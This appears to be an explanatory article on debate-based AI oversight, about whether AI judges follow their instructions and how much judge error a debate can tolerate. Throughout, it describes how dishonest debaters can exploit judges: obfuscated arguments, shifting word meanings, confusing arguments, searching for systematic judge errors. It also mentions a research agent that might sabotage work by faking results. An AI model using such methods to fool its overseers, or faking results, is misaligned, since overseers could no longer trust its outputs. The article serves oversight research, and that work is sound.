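# How reliably AI judges follow instructions in debate-based oversight

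## What is debate-based oversight, and what does the judge do?

Debate-based oversight is a method for training and checking AI systems. Two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge decides which one won. The verdict serves as the reward, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Proponents hope that honest arguments will win most often. In the original proposal, the judge was a person. Increasingly, it is a language model with written instructions on how to decide, and the method then works only if the model follows them.

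Debate-based oversight is meant for tasks where ordinary human feedback is not enough. Developers commonly train language models by having people rate outputs and then making the highly rated kind more frequent. This works when people can recognise a good result, even if they could not produce it themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, where a person may be unable to control the robot by hand but can still see whether the flip succeeded. Other work is too hard even to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and build its paper around the most surprising one, and even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the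 full output directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds more ordinary reasons why people give wrong answers, including bias, missing expertise and questions that take more computation than a person can manage.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, a model trained on their feedback will learn to sound truthful without necessarily being so. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods of giving correct feedback to AI systems whose work the overseer cannot easily check.

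### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The fourth step needs a rule in ordinary language. Under the paper's sample rule, the agent that "said the most useful true thing" wins.

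The running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to settle the question in Alaska's favor. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects further statements to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The game does not end when the judge first feels sure, because later statements can change the judge's opinion, as they do twice in this example.

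The judge did not have to list the world's destinations or weigh every argument about them. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks its best reply at every turn, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about two professional Go players by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), debate is appealing because the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, not solve the problem.

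The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and after training a developer can use the model's answer without running a debate. Irving and colleagues leave the claim to be tested by experiment. It depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation doesn't help the honest side unless it affects the judge's decision. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests there may be a threshold, with debate correcting the mistakes of judges above it and amplifying the biases of judges below it, but presents this as only an intuition.

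AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate-based oversight because they have no separate judge.

### Consultancy and recursive debate

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to test whether the opposing debater adds anything. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides whether to accept it. The expert is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This deliberately represents a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model argues just as hard for false answers as for true ones. In their experiment, people played all the roles, and the questions were about stories the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.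 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is sometimes forced to argue for wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as the cleaner baseline.

Debate in its usual form is also recursive, meaning that the debaters repeatedly split the disputed claim into smaller ones and argue about only one of them. The judge decides the small claim at the end, called the leaf claim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a smaller version of their example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must say how the seven divide between the two halves of the range, and she says four up to 8 and three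 from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the count for the second half. Alice then has to split that half, Bob picks again, and after two more rounds she is defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and that one number. Newer protocols change how the debaters choose which claims to pursue, but the judge still comes in at the end. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater splits the problem, the other assigns probabilities to the parts, and human judgment enters only in the final round. Li and colleagues let the second debater either choose a sub-claim to pursue or show that the whole argument would fail if a few of its parts were wrong. Recursion saves the judge a great deal of work, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on one small decision, so a judge who thinks 9 is prime would accept Alice's count of seven.

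### How the judge came to be an AI

Even short debates take time to read, and training requires many of them. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed having people judge some of the debates and training a model to predict their verdicts. The model would then judge most of the rest. Assuming that judging is easier than debating, the model could be less capable than the debaters and would need less training data. Developers could check the model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

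The judge in the paper's own experiment was already a machine, a very simple image classifier that received six pixels from a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters committed to different labels and took turns revealing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The classifier was trained on labelled images and received no instructions.

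Once language models could follow written instructions, researchers could describe the judge's job in a prompt instead of collecting human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, using existing models in place of human judges on nine tasks, with about five million model calls. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) then used a prompted judge to supply the training reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater.) The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight separate verdicts on each debate about a mathematics solution, and a debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, less any penalties for format or length. The judge was kept fixed while the debaters improved. It was deliberately weaker than the debaters, to imitate a developer who uses the previous generation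 of models to supervise the next.

A trained judge learns its standard from examples of human verdicts. Any written rules went to the human raters, and the model copies what the raters did, including the times they strayed from the rules. A prompted judge is given the rules in words and applies them using what it learned in general training, though it may never have seen a human verdict on a debate. Developers can measure how well a trained judge predicts people by holding back some of the human verdicts. With a prompted judge, they first need to establish whether its verdict follows the prompt at all. The two approaches can also be combined. Kenton and colleagues suggested fine-tuning judges on judging debates, because they suspected the task was unfamiliar to their models, whose training had favoured answering questions directly.

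Results with human judges can't be assumed to apply to AI judges of either kind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the AI judges they tested made no comparable gain, and in some settings accuracy fell.

### Following instructions, being accurate and agreeing with people

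People who call a judge "reliable" may mean any of three things. Instruction following means deciding by the rules in the judge's instructions, whether or not the verdict is correct. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. Agreement is the share that match what a human judge would have decided.

An AI judge can agree with people and still be inaccurate, because people are sometimes wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants chose the correct statement only 41.3% of the time before they read the debate, so an AI judge that matched them perfectly at that stage would have been wrong more often than right.

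Agreement with a person's preference can also fail when a rule is followed exactly, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) showed outside debate. The researchers took human ratings of pairs of AI responses and had a computer apply one fixed rule exactly to the scores on each criterion to pick a winner, with no AI judge involved. When the scores came from the same person whose overall preference they wanted to match, the computed winner contradicted that person's preference in 0.6% of comparisons. When they used the average of other raters' scores instead, it did so in 28.8%.

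Instruction following and accuracy are the most important pair for debate. In the vacation example, suppose Bali really is the better choice. The judge's instructions are to decide only on points the debaters raise and to treat an unanswered objection as sound.

| | Verdict is right (Bali) | Verdict is wrong (Alaska) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge follows its instructions** | Bob answers the passport objection, and the judge decides on that answer. | Bob forgets about expedited service. The objection stands, and the judge picks Alaska as instructed. |
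| **Judge ignores its instructions** | Bob forgets about expedited service, but the judge favours Bali from its training and picks it anyway. | Bob answers the objection, but the judge favours Alaska from its training and picks it anyway. |

A judge can follow its instructions and still get the answer wrong, which is a practical concern. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts in their human debates and found that in 46% of them, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The judge may have done nothing wrong in those cases.

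A judge that disobeys its instructions but gets the answer right is harder to notice, because its verdict is correct. The best illustration comes from a study outside debate, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), in which thirteen AI judges marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer in the prompt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked 98.5% of answers correctly on a set of science questions. The researchers then replaced each reference with a wrong answer of the same type. The judges still had to mark whether the candidate answer matched the reference, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, about chance. Across the judges, many of the errors came from rejecting an answer that plainly matched the reference. The failure is not universal, since the newer GPT-5 lost only about two points in the same test. But GPT-4o had scored slightly higher than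 GPT-5 before the swap, so nobody could have told from those first scores which of the two was using the reference.

High accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that a judge follows its instructions. A model's prior is the set of beliefs or preferences it has before it reads the case and the instructions. Suppose the stated rules always lead to the correct verdict, and the judge's prior leads to the same verdict in a share *a* of the test cases and to the opposite one in the rest. If the judge follows the rules in a share *f* of the cases where the two conflict, its accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*. With *a* at 95%, a judge that ignores its instructions scores 95%, one that follows them in half of the conflicts scores 97.5%, and one that always follows them scores 100%. The scores are this close because only one case in twenty tests whether the judge follows its instructions. Yet debate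 is meant for questions that the judge cannot settle from its existing knowledge, where its prior is least likely to be right by luck and a debater can learn to cause any mistake that recurs.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found this problem in thirteen AI judges that classified user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy, again with no debate involved. Removing the policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than two percentage points, because the policy roughly matched what the models had already learned in training. The researchers then rewrote the policy so that more than 15% of the verdicts on a multilingual set of requests should have changed, but on average 5% did. They call the degree to which a judge's verdicts change with the stated rules "steerability", and found no consistent correlation between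 steerability and accuracy across the thirteen judges.

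## What are debate judges told to do, and why does each instruction matter?

Researchers have not settled on one set of instructions for debate judges. Most of the rules come from two proposals designed for human judges, one by Irving and colleagues and one in Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). Experimenters have since dropped some rules, changed others and added new ones about quotations and confidence. How the judge applies a rule matters more than how it is worded, because debaters learn from verdicts and will learn to ignore any rule the judge doesn't apply.

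### What counts as winning

Under the sample rule from 2018, the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing. The judge has to reward both truth and usefulness, because otherwise a debater could win with a true but useless statement, such as that Bali is an island, or with a convenient invention, such as a passport office that issues passports in an hour.

Judging whether a claim is true turned out to be awkward. In their follow-up report, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. They instead had the judge choose the better of two answers. *Writeup* already used a comparison like this. One debater defends a claim, the other attaches an objection to it, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

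Michael and colleagues instead told their human judges to work out which of two answers the question's writer had marked as correct. This made verdicts easy to score, but when a question was ambiguous or contained a mistake, the judge had to guess what its writer had been thinking. The same instructions would not suit an AI judge helping a user with a real question, because there is no answer key. The judge would have to resolve any ambiguity from the user's situation and goals.

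Irving and colleagues also hold debaters to their opening answers. If Alice proposes Alaska for a vacation, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Their experiment with handwritten digits gives some idea of how much this rule helps. When the liar could win with any wrong label, instead of one chosen in advance, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the judge saw six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% when the judge saw four.

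### One refuted point is enough

Irving and colleagues want judges to require a debater to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In ordinary competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for every opposing argument it fails to answer.

The rule allows debates to be short. A debate follows a single line of argument, so Alice must be able to pick the weakest point in Bob's case and have the debate decided on it. Suppose instead that the judge counts the claims left unrefuted, that both debaters have the same word limit, and that refuting a claim takes twice as many words as making it. If Bob makes ten false claims, Alice has room to refute only five, and the judge counts the other five in Bob's favour. Debaters trained under this judge would learn to pad their cases.

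In this invented debate, the rule decides the outcome. A town closed a footbridge after a flood, and Alice and Bob are debating whether it is safe to reopen. Bob says it is and gives three reasons: an inspector found no visible cracks last week, the bridge has carried people for forty years without an accident, and it passed a load test at well above the legal minimum. Alice says it isn't. She has room for one reply and uses it to point out that the load test report is dated two years before the flood. Bob admits that the date is right but answers that his other two reasons stand, and he reminds the judge that children now have to walk to school along a main road.

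A judge who obeys the rule picks Alice, because Bob presented the test as proof that the bridge is strong now and Alice showed that it doesn't prove this. A judge who weighs overall persuasiveness picks Bob, because his side has two sound reasons and some worried parents, while Alice's has only what looks like a quibble about a date.

The bridge may be safe even though Alice won, in which case the judge followed the rule and got the answer wrong. The reason for the rule is its effect on what Bob argues next time. He has no reason to leave out the old load test if he can win despite a refuted point. If any refuted point makes him lose, he will leave it out, and the next debate will be about the inspection, which is the evidence that bears on whether the bridge is safe.

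Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find the rule unintuitive, which would make explicit instruction important. They noted that a judge might be tempted to keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown a less convincing one to be misleading. They also saw a problem with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, where the conclusion can be probable even if any single piece is unsound. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. If Bob had called the load test weak evidence because of its age, Alice could not have beaten him by mentioning its date.

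### Misleading statements

The 2018 proposal would also have the judge punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question goes unanswered. Under the stricter version in *Writeup*, the judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so compelling evidence that a debater has lied settles the whole debate. Barnes and Christiano preferred this to weighing each side's arguments, which can be much harder than detecting a lie.

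With a forgiving judge, a debater loses only one claim when the opponent exposes a lie, but may win the debate if the lie goes undetected. The debater would therefore learn to tell many lies and abandon the ones that are exposed.

The assumption that one debater is honest will often be false. *Writeup* argues that honesty is still the best strategy as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, however the judge decides between two dishonest debaters. This seems right for debaters who have finished learning. Early in training, though, both may be dishonest, and the assumption then gives the judge little help in deciding which to reward. Barnes and Christiano had not resolved how the assumption would affect training.

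Michael and colleagues dropped the penalty for lying because their debaters, though skilled, sometimes misread the stories, and the judge could not always tell whether someone had lied. The judges developed a similar norm anyway, and usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. But a dishonest debater could sometimes persuade the judge that the honest one was lying, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A strict penalty therefore also rewards false accusations unless the judge checks each one before acting on it. Michael and colleagues still expect the penalty to become more useful as debaters get stronger and make fewer innocent mistakes.

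### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to debate. Irving and colleagues say the judge should reward a debater who admits this and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. On the vacation question, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could defeat her by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

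Debaters can sometimes demonstrate ignorance by playing out their disagreement. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to settle. Bob then plays to win quickly while Alice plays to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question could be settled; otherwise, Alice was right.

A judge can get the rule about admitting ignorance wrong in either direction. If admissions of ignorance never win, debaters will learn to guess confidently about unanswerable questions, and users will be unable to tell those guesses from knowledge. If admissions win too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Developers would soon notice the second problem because the debates would be useless, but they might never notice the first.

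Experiments have often made this rule impossible to apply. Michael and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Michael and colleagues also told their AI debaters never to give up their initial answer. Only the judge could express doubt, by giving a probability close to 50%.

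### Deciding only the final claim

In a recursive debate, the judge should decide the last, smallest claim, and that decision settles the whole debate. Under the rules in *Writeup*, each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then raises objections to the other's argument. The debaters concede some objections and challenge others, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides who won the final round. The judge should use the earlier rounds only to understand what the final claims mean.

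If the judge considers the whole debate, a debater who is losing the narrow point can still win with a more impressive opening. Debaters would then put their effort into openings, and the judge would again face a large argument that is too hard to assess, which recursion was supposed to prevent.

A dishonest debater can exploit this rule by making a misleading argument in which every claim is true, which leaves the honest debater no false claim to challenge. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by adding a question to each round about which answer the round's claims support. The honest debater can steer the debate to that question and explain why the true claims don't support the dishonest debater's answer.

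A second instruction covers debates that end early because nobody has anything left to challenge. The judge should then assume that any objection a debater conceded was probably valid, and that the other claims have no obvious good objections. This saves a great deal of reading, since the judge can accept a claim without checking it if a capable opponent didn't challenge it.

A judge can follow this instruction perfectly and still be fooled. Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a very large number that is known to have prime factors but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false but cannot tell which without factoring the number, and so cannot raise a specific objection. They called such cases obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell,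 a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest argument.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where debaters could quote the text. As a fallback, they describe a more cautious rule under which a judge sides with a debater only when that debater has provided positive proof. This rule protects against arguments that nobody can refute, but it makes debate much less powerful because the judge can no longer learn anything from an opponent's failure to reply.

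### Cross-examination

Debaters have limited space, so their statements are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this by changing what a word means from one round to the next. One physics question in *Writeup* involves an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean water spills. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't change. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the dishonest one can switch to the meaning that makes that step correct.

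The judge can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Barnes and Christiano's solution lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. The questioner may ask the question roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. This would be easy to arrange with AI debaters, but for people the researchers had to design substitutes, such as having a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate answer the question.

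The judge's job is to hold debaters to what their copies said under cross-examination. In an example about counting primes, the dishonest debater claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10", and its copy says under cross-examination that this means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the claim is false. But if the judge lets the debater reply that 5 was included all along, cross-examination has achieved nothing, and debaters will learn to be as vague as possible. Similarly, a debater who declines to say whether a statement is true should not be able to rely on it later.

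### Quotations, outside knowledge and confidence

The experiments on reading comprehension added a rule about evidence, because a judge who has not read the story needs to know which quotations are real. Khan and colleagues had debaters put quotations inside tags. A program searched the story for the exact words of each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only the verified ones. Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow and warned debaters in the rules that altering one would mean immediate disqualification.

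If the judge trusts unverified quotations, debaters have an incentive to make them up. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes trusted unverified quotations despite being told not to. Verified quotations can also mislead. If a character says "I never believed he was guilty", a debater can quote "he was guilty" and pass the check. The judge therefore still has to consider whether a real quotation supports the claim, and the opponent has to supply the missing words.

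Outside knowledge is harder to regulate. A verdict is useful for training only if it depends on what the debaters said, because debaters learn nothing about arguing well when the judge already knows the answer and votes for it. The two reading experiments dealt with this mostly through their design, by using little-known science fiction stories and hiding the text from judges. Khan and colleagues recommend hiding information because a judge who knows as much as the debaters can disregard the transcript. The rules that Michael and colleagues gave their AI debaters describe the judge's job but don't mention outside knowledge. Their human judges had almost never read the stories, but an AI judge might have, since the stories are in the public domain and probably appear in training data. Michael and colleagues warn that it could then answer from memory.

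A judge can't set aside everything it knows, because it needs basic knowledge such as what a prime number is. A sensible instruction would let the judge use general knowledge to check reasoning but leave disputed facts to the debaters. *Writeup* also has the judge accept any claim that both debaters agree on. Irving and colleagues show why this could help, using a dispute over a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept three statements, and Alice rejects a fourth that plainly follows from them. The judge can rule against her without understanding the terms. An AI judge would probably recognise the mathematics and might try to work out the answer itself, which is a different task from judging the debate and one that it may do badly on harder material.

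Instructions about confidence differ the most. In Irving and colleagues' basic game, the judge only picks a winner. They note that this encourages a losing debater to gamble on risky or misleading arguments, and suggest that the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue the debate. Ignoring the deduction, a judge who said 50% scored −1, while a judge who said 99% scored about −0.01 if that answer was right and about −6.6 if it was wrong. Judges therefore did best by reporting their true beliefs, and the researchers used a leaderboard to motivate them. A prompted AI judge can read the scoring rule in its instructions, but a bad score has no effect on it unless a developer uses the score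 to train it.

Khan and colleagues had an AI judge choose answer A or B. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to those two letters, so the judge did not have to state a number.

How debaters' own probabilities are scored also matters. Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever number turned out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters maximise an expected score instead of their chance of winning. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 bits more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 7.6 bits less when it is false, so the honest debater scores about 0.12 bits higher on average.

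### Signs that a judge is ignoring the rules

Several of these instructions probably conflict with a language model's training, which largely rewards correct and helpful answers. A debate judge may have to vote against the answer it judges correct because that answer's defender lost the argument. It may also have to disregard two good reasons because a third one failed, or reward a debater for saying that nobody knows. Treating a quotation as unverified when a program has marked it so looks much easier, but Khan and colleagues saw lapses even with this instruction.

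Lapses are easiest to see when the judge gives reasons. In one of Michael and colleagues' human debates, the question was why a Russian spy had sold small arms to some Cubans. After the first round the judge leaned towards Debater B, complaining that A's evidence did not mention arms, although A had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms and ammunition". A protested, and the judge apologised. At the end the judge correctly favoured A's answer, giving it a probability of 99%, partly because B had not contested A's later evidence.

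The table lists what a reader could look for in an AI judge's explanation and what a simple program could check. An explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict, so one that shows no problems is only weak evidence that the judge followed its instructions.

| Instruction | Sign that the judge ignored it | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the most useful true thing | The judge praises clear writing, or a true remark that has no bearing on the question | Very little |
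| Hold debaters to their opening answers | The judge credits a debater for a new and better answer | Whether the stated answer changed |
| Treat one refuted point as enough | The judge agrees that a point failed, then decides "on balance" for the debater who made it | Whether the debater formally conceded the objection |
| Punish exposed misleading statements | The judge mentions the deception and treats it as a minor flaw | Only simple cases, such as an altered quotation |
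| Reward justified ignorance | The judge prefers a definite answer for being definite, or accepts "nobody can know" without an argument | How often debaters claim ignorance, but not whether they should |
| Decide only the final claim | The reasons come from earlier rounds | Which round the judge's quotations come from |
| Hold debaters to cross-examination answers | The judge adopts a new meaning for a word and never mentions the earlier answer | Whether a quoted answer matches the record |
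| Trust only verified quotations | The verdict relies on a quotation marked as unverified | Whether the words appear in the source |
| Leave disputed facts to the debaters | The judge cites a fact that neither debater mentioned | Some cases, by searching the transcript for the fact |
| State an honest probability | The judge reports 95% after every debate, including confusing ones | How often the judge is right at each level of confidence, if the answers are known |

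Developers often don't need the judge to enforce rules that a program can check. Before the judge reads anything, software can remove a false quotation or disqualify a debater who changes answers. That leaves the judge with rules that require judgement, such as those about whether a point really failed or whether ignorance is justified. Developers will find it much harder to tell whether the judge followed those rules.

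## How much judge error can a debate tolerate?

A debate can tolerate many random judge errors, but very few that recur on the same kinds of argument. The original theory doesn't address this difference because it assumes the judge makes no errors.

### The theorem and its perfect judge

Irving and colleagues took their main theoretical argument from computational complexity, the field that sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, which reads the question and the debate and answers yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters can be arbitrarily powerful.

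The range of problems that H can settle grows with the number of statements it hears:

- With no debaters, H can settle only the problems it can solve itself, a class called P.
- If Alice makes one statement, H can settle any problem whose solution is easy to check, such as a sudoku. This class is NP.
- If Bob can reply, Alice wins only if she finds a statement that survives every possible reply.
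- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example.

Alice is right about question q if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H accepts. In symbols, this is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time H so that optimal debaters produce the correct answer. Cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, a larger class, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

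The theorem lets the designer choose a different H for each problem. For Go, H checks that the moves are legal and counts the score. For counting primes, it checks some additions and tests whether one number is prime. Writing instructions for an AI judge is the informal counterpart of choosing H. The theorem assumes that the judge then carries out the check exactly, so it offers no guarantee for a judge that does so 99% of the time. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

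A single consistent judge error can decide a debate. Suppose a debate has twenty moves, ten by each side, with two options at each move. It can end in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. If the honest debater has exactly one winning option at each turn and always plays it, the liar's ten choices determine which of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endings the debate reaches. If the judge always gets one of those endings wrong, an optimal liar will steer the debate there and win. But if the judge instead has a 1% chance of error each time it judges, whatever the ending, the liar gains nothing by choosing one ending over another. The honest debater then wins 99% of the time, however many moves the debate has.

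### Is there a threshold?

People are prone to belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge believed, Bob might be unable to change the judge's mind, because his refutation could rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They took the PSPACE result to indicate that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do.

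*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes biased judges on both sides of such a threshold. A judge who adjusts when a debater points out the bias could end up deciding without it. A judge who welcomes any statement that fits the bias, and resists arguments against it, would reward debaters for appealing to it, and debate would then give worse answers than asking the judge directly. On this account, a judge's willingness to accept correction matters as much as initial accuracy. For an AI judge, that willingness depends partly on instruction following, since a rule such as "treat an unanswered objection as sound" requires the judge to accept correction.

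The paper warns that the range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. The threshold probably depends on the protocol too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge, adding a rebuttal turn nearly restored the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with a shorter debate.

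A judge can also fail when the debaters say only true things. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debates in which the debaters reveal relevant features of the world one at a time. Some questions need as many rounds as there are features, so stopping early is risky. The paper also describes a biased judge who always expects no further evidence for the other answer. This judge changes sides after every round, very confident each time, so the last speaker wins. A dishonest debater can also stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Irving and colleagues note that developers can ask for the judge's opinion after each statement and see whether it settles, which could at least help them detect the swings.

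### Random and systematic error

Suppose the winner of each debate receives +1 and the loser −1, and the honest debater should win every time under the stated rules. The judge follows the rules 90% of the time and otherwise picks the wrong side, with its errors occurring at random. The honest debater then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 per debate, and the dishonest one averages −0.8. Training will be slower than with a perfect judge, but it will still favour honesty. If the judge's error rate is *e*, the honest debater averages 1 − 2*e*, so the incentive disappears only when the judge is wrong half the time. Repeated judging can reduce errors further. If the judge reads a debate five times and each reading has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority verdict is wrong only 0.9% of the time.

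Another judge might apply its rules correctly to 99% of arguments but always misapply one rule to the other 1%. This judge is far more accurate on average, but a liar who can try 200 independent arguments has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding one that exploits the error. The liar can then reuse that argument. Having the judge read it five times doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

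The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Each argument has its own independent 1% chance of hitting the error. If the 200 attempts were only rewordings of ten arguments, the probability would be nearer 10%.
- The liar can tell when an argument has worked. In training, the reward provides this information.
- The mistake is enough to decide the debate, and the honest debater can't undo it by pointing it out.

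The table shows the liar's chance of success for other error rates and numbers of attempts.

| Share of arguments the judge always gets wrong | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

To keep the liar's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts below 5%, the judge could misapply its rules to no more than about one argument in 3,900. Training can involve far more than 200 attempts. An honest debater can also find the judge's errors by chance, but can search only among true arguments.

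A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's errors even when no individual error is predictable. Suppose a judge errs 10% of the time on clear arguments and 50% of the time on confusing ones. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a liar who learns to be confusing raises their average score from −0.8 to 0. Errors average out in the honest debater's favour only if their frequency doesn't depend on what the debaters say.

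The experiment with handwritten digits shows how a search can find a judge's weak spots. When Irving and colleagues gave the judge six random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. In the debates, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, with a 5 particularly easy to pass off as an 8 and a 4 as a 9. The researchers thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could not point to a black pixel where an 8 would have been white.

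The liar found these weak spots with a search program that played out 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score how they ended. The researchers also ran a separate game for each of an image's nine wrong labels, and counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine lies succeeded. Even against this search, the judge was far more accurate with debate than without it. But the remaining errors were no longer scattered, and a debater trained against this judge would learn to claim that digits were 8s and 9s.

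### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to establish before relying on an imperfect judge. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The sketch, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest.

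Three of the sketch's symbols describe the judging:

- **H** is human judgement, which may be an average over several people.
- **S** is the simulated human judge, the model that actually decides the debates.
- **M** is an ideal computation that would be far too expensive to run. It would write out every possible argument and counterargument and call on simulated human judges at the end of every branch.

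Debate is needed because the developer can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue first that a well-trained agent gives nearly the same answers as M would, and second that M's answers are mostly true. The second step depends on the verdicts that go into M. They argue that random errors in these verdicts should cancel out over training, so the developer has to limit only the systematic ones. The argument therefore needs two claims: that H has bounded systematic error about reality, and that S has bounded systematic error about H.

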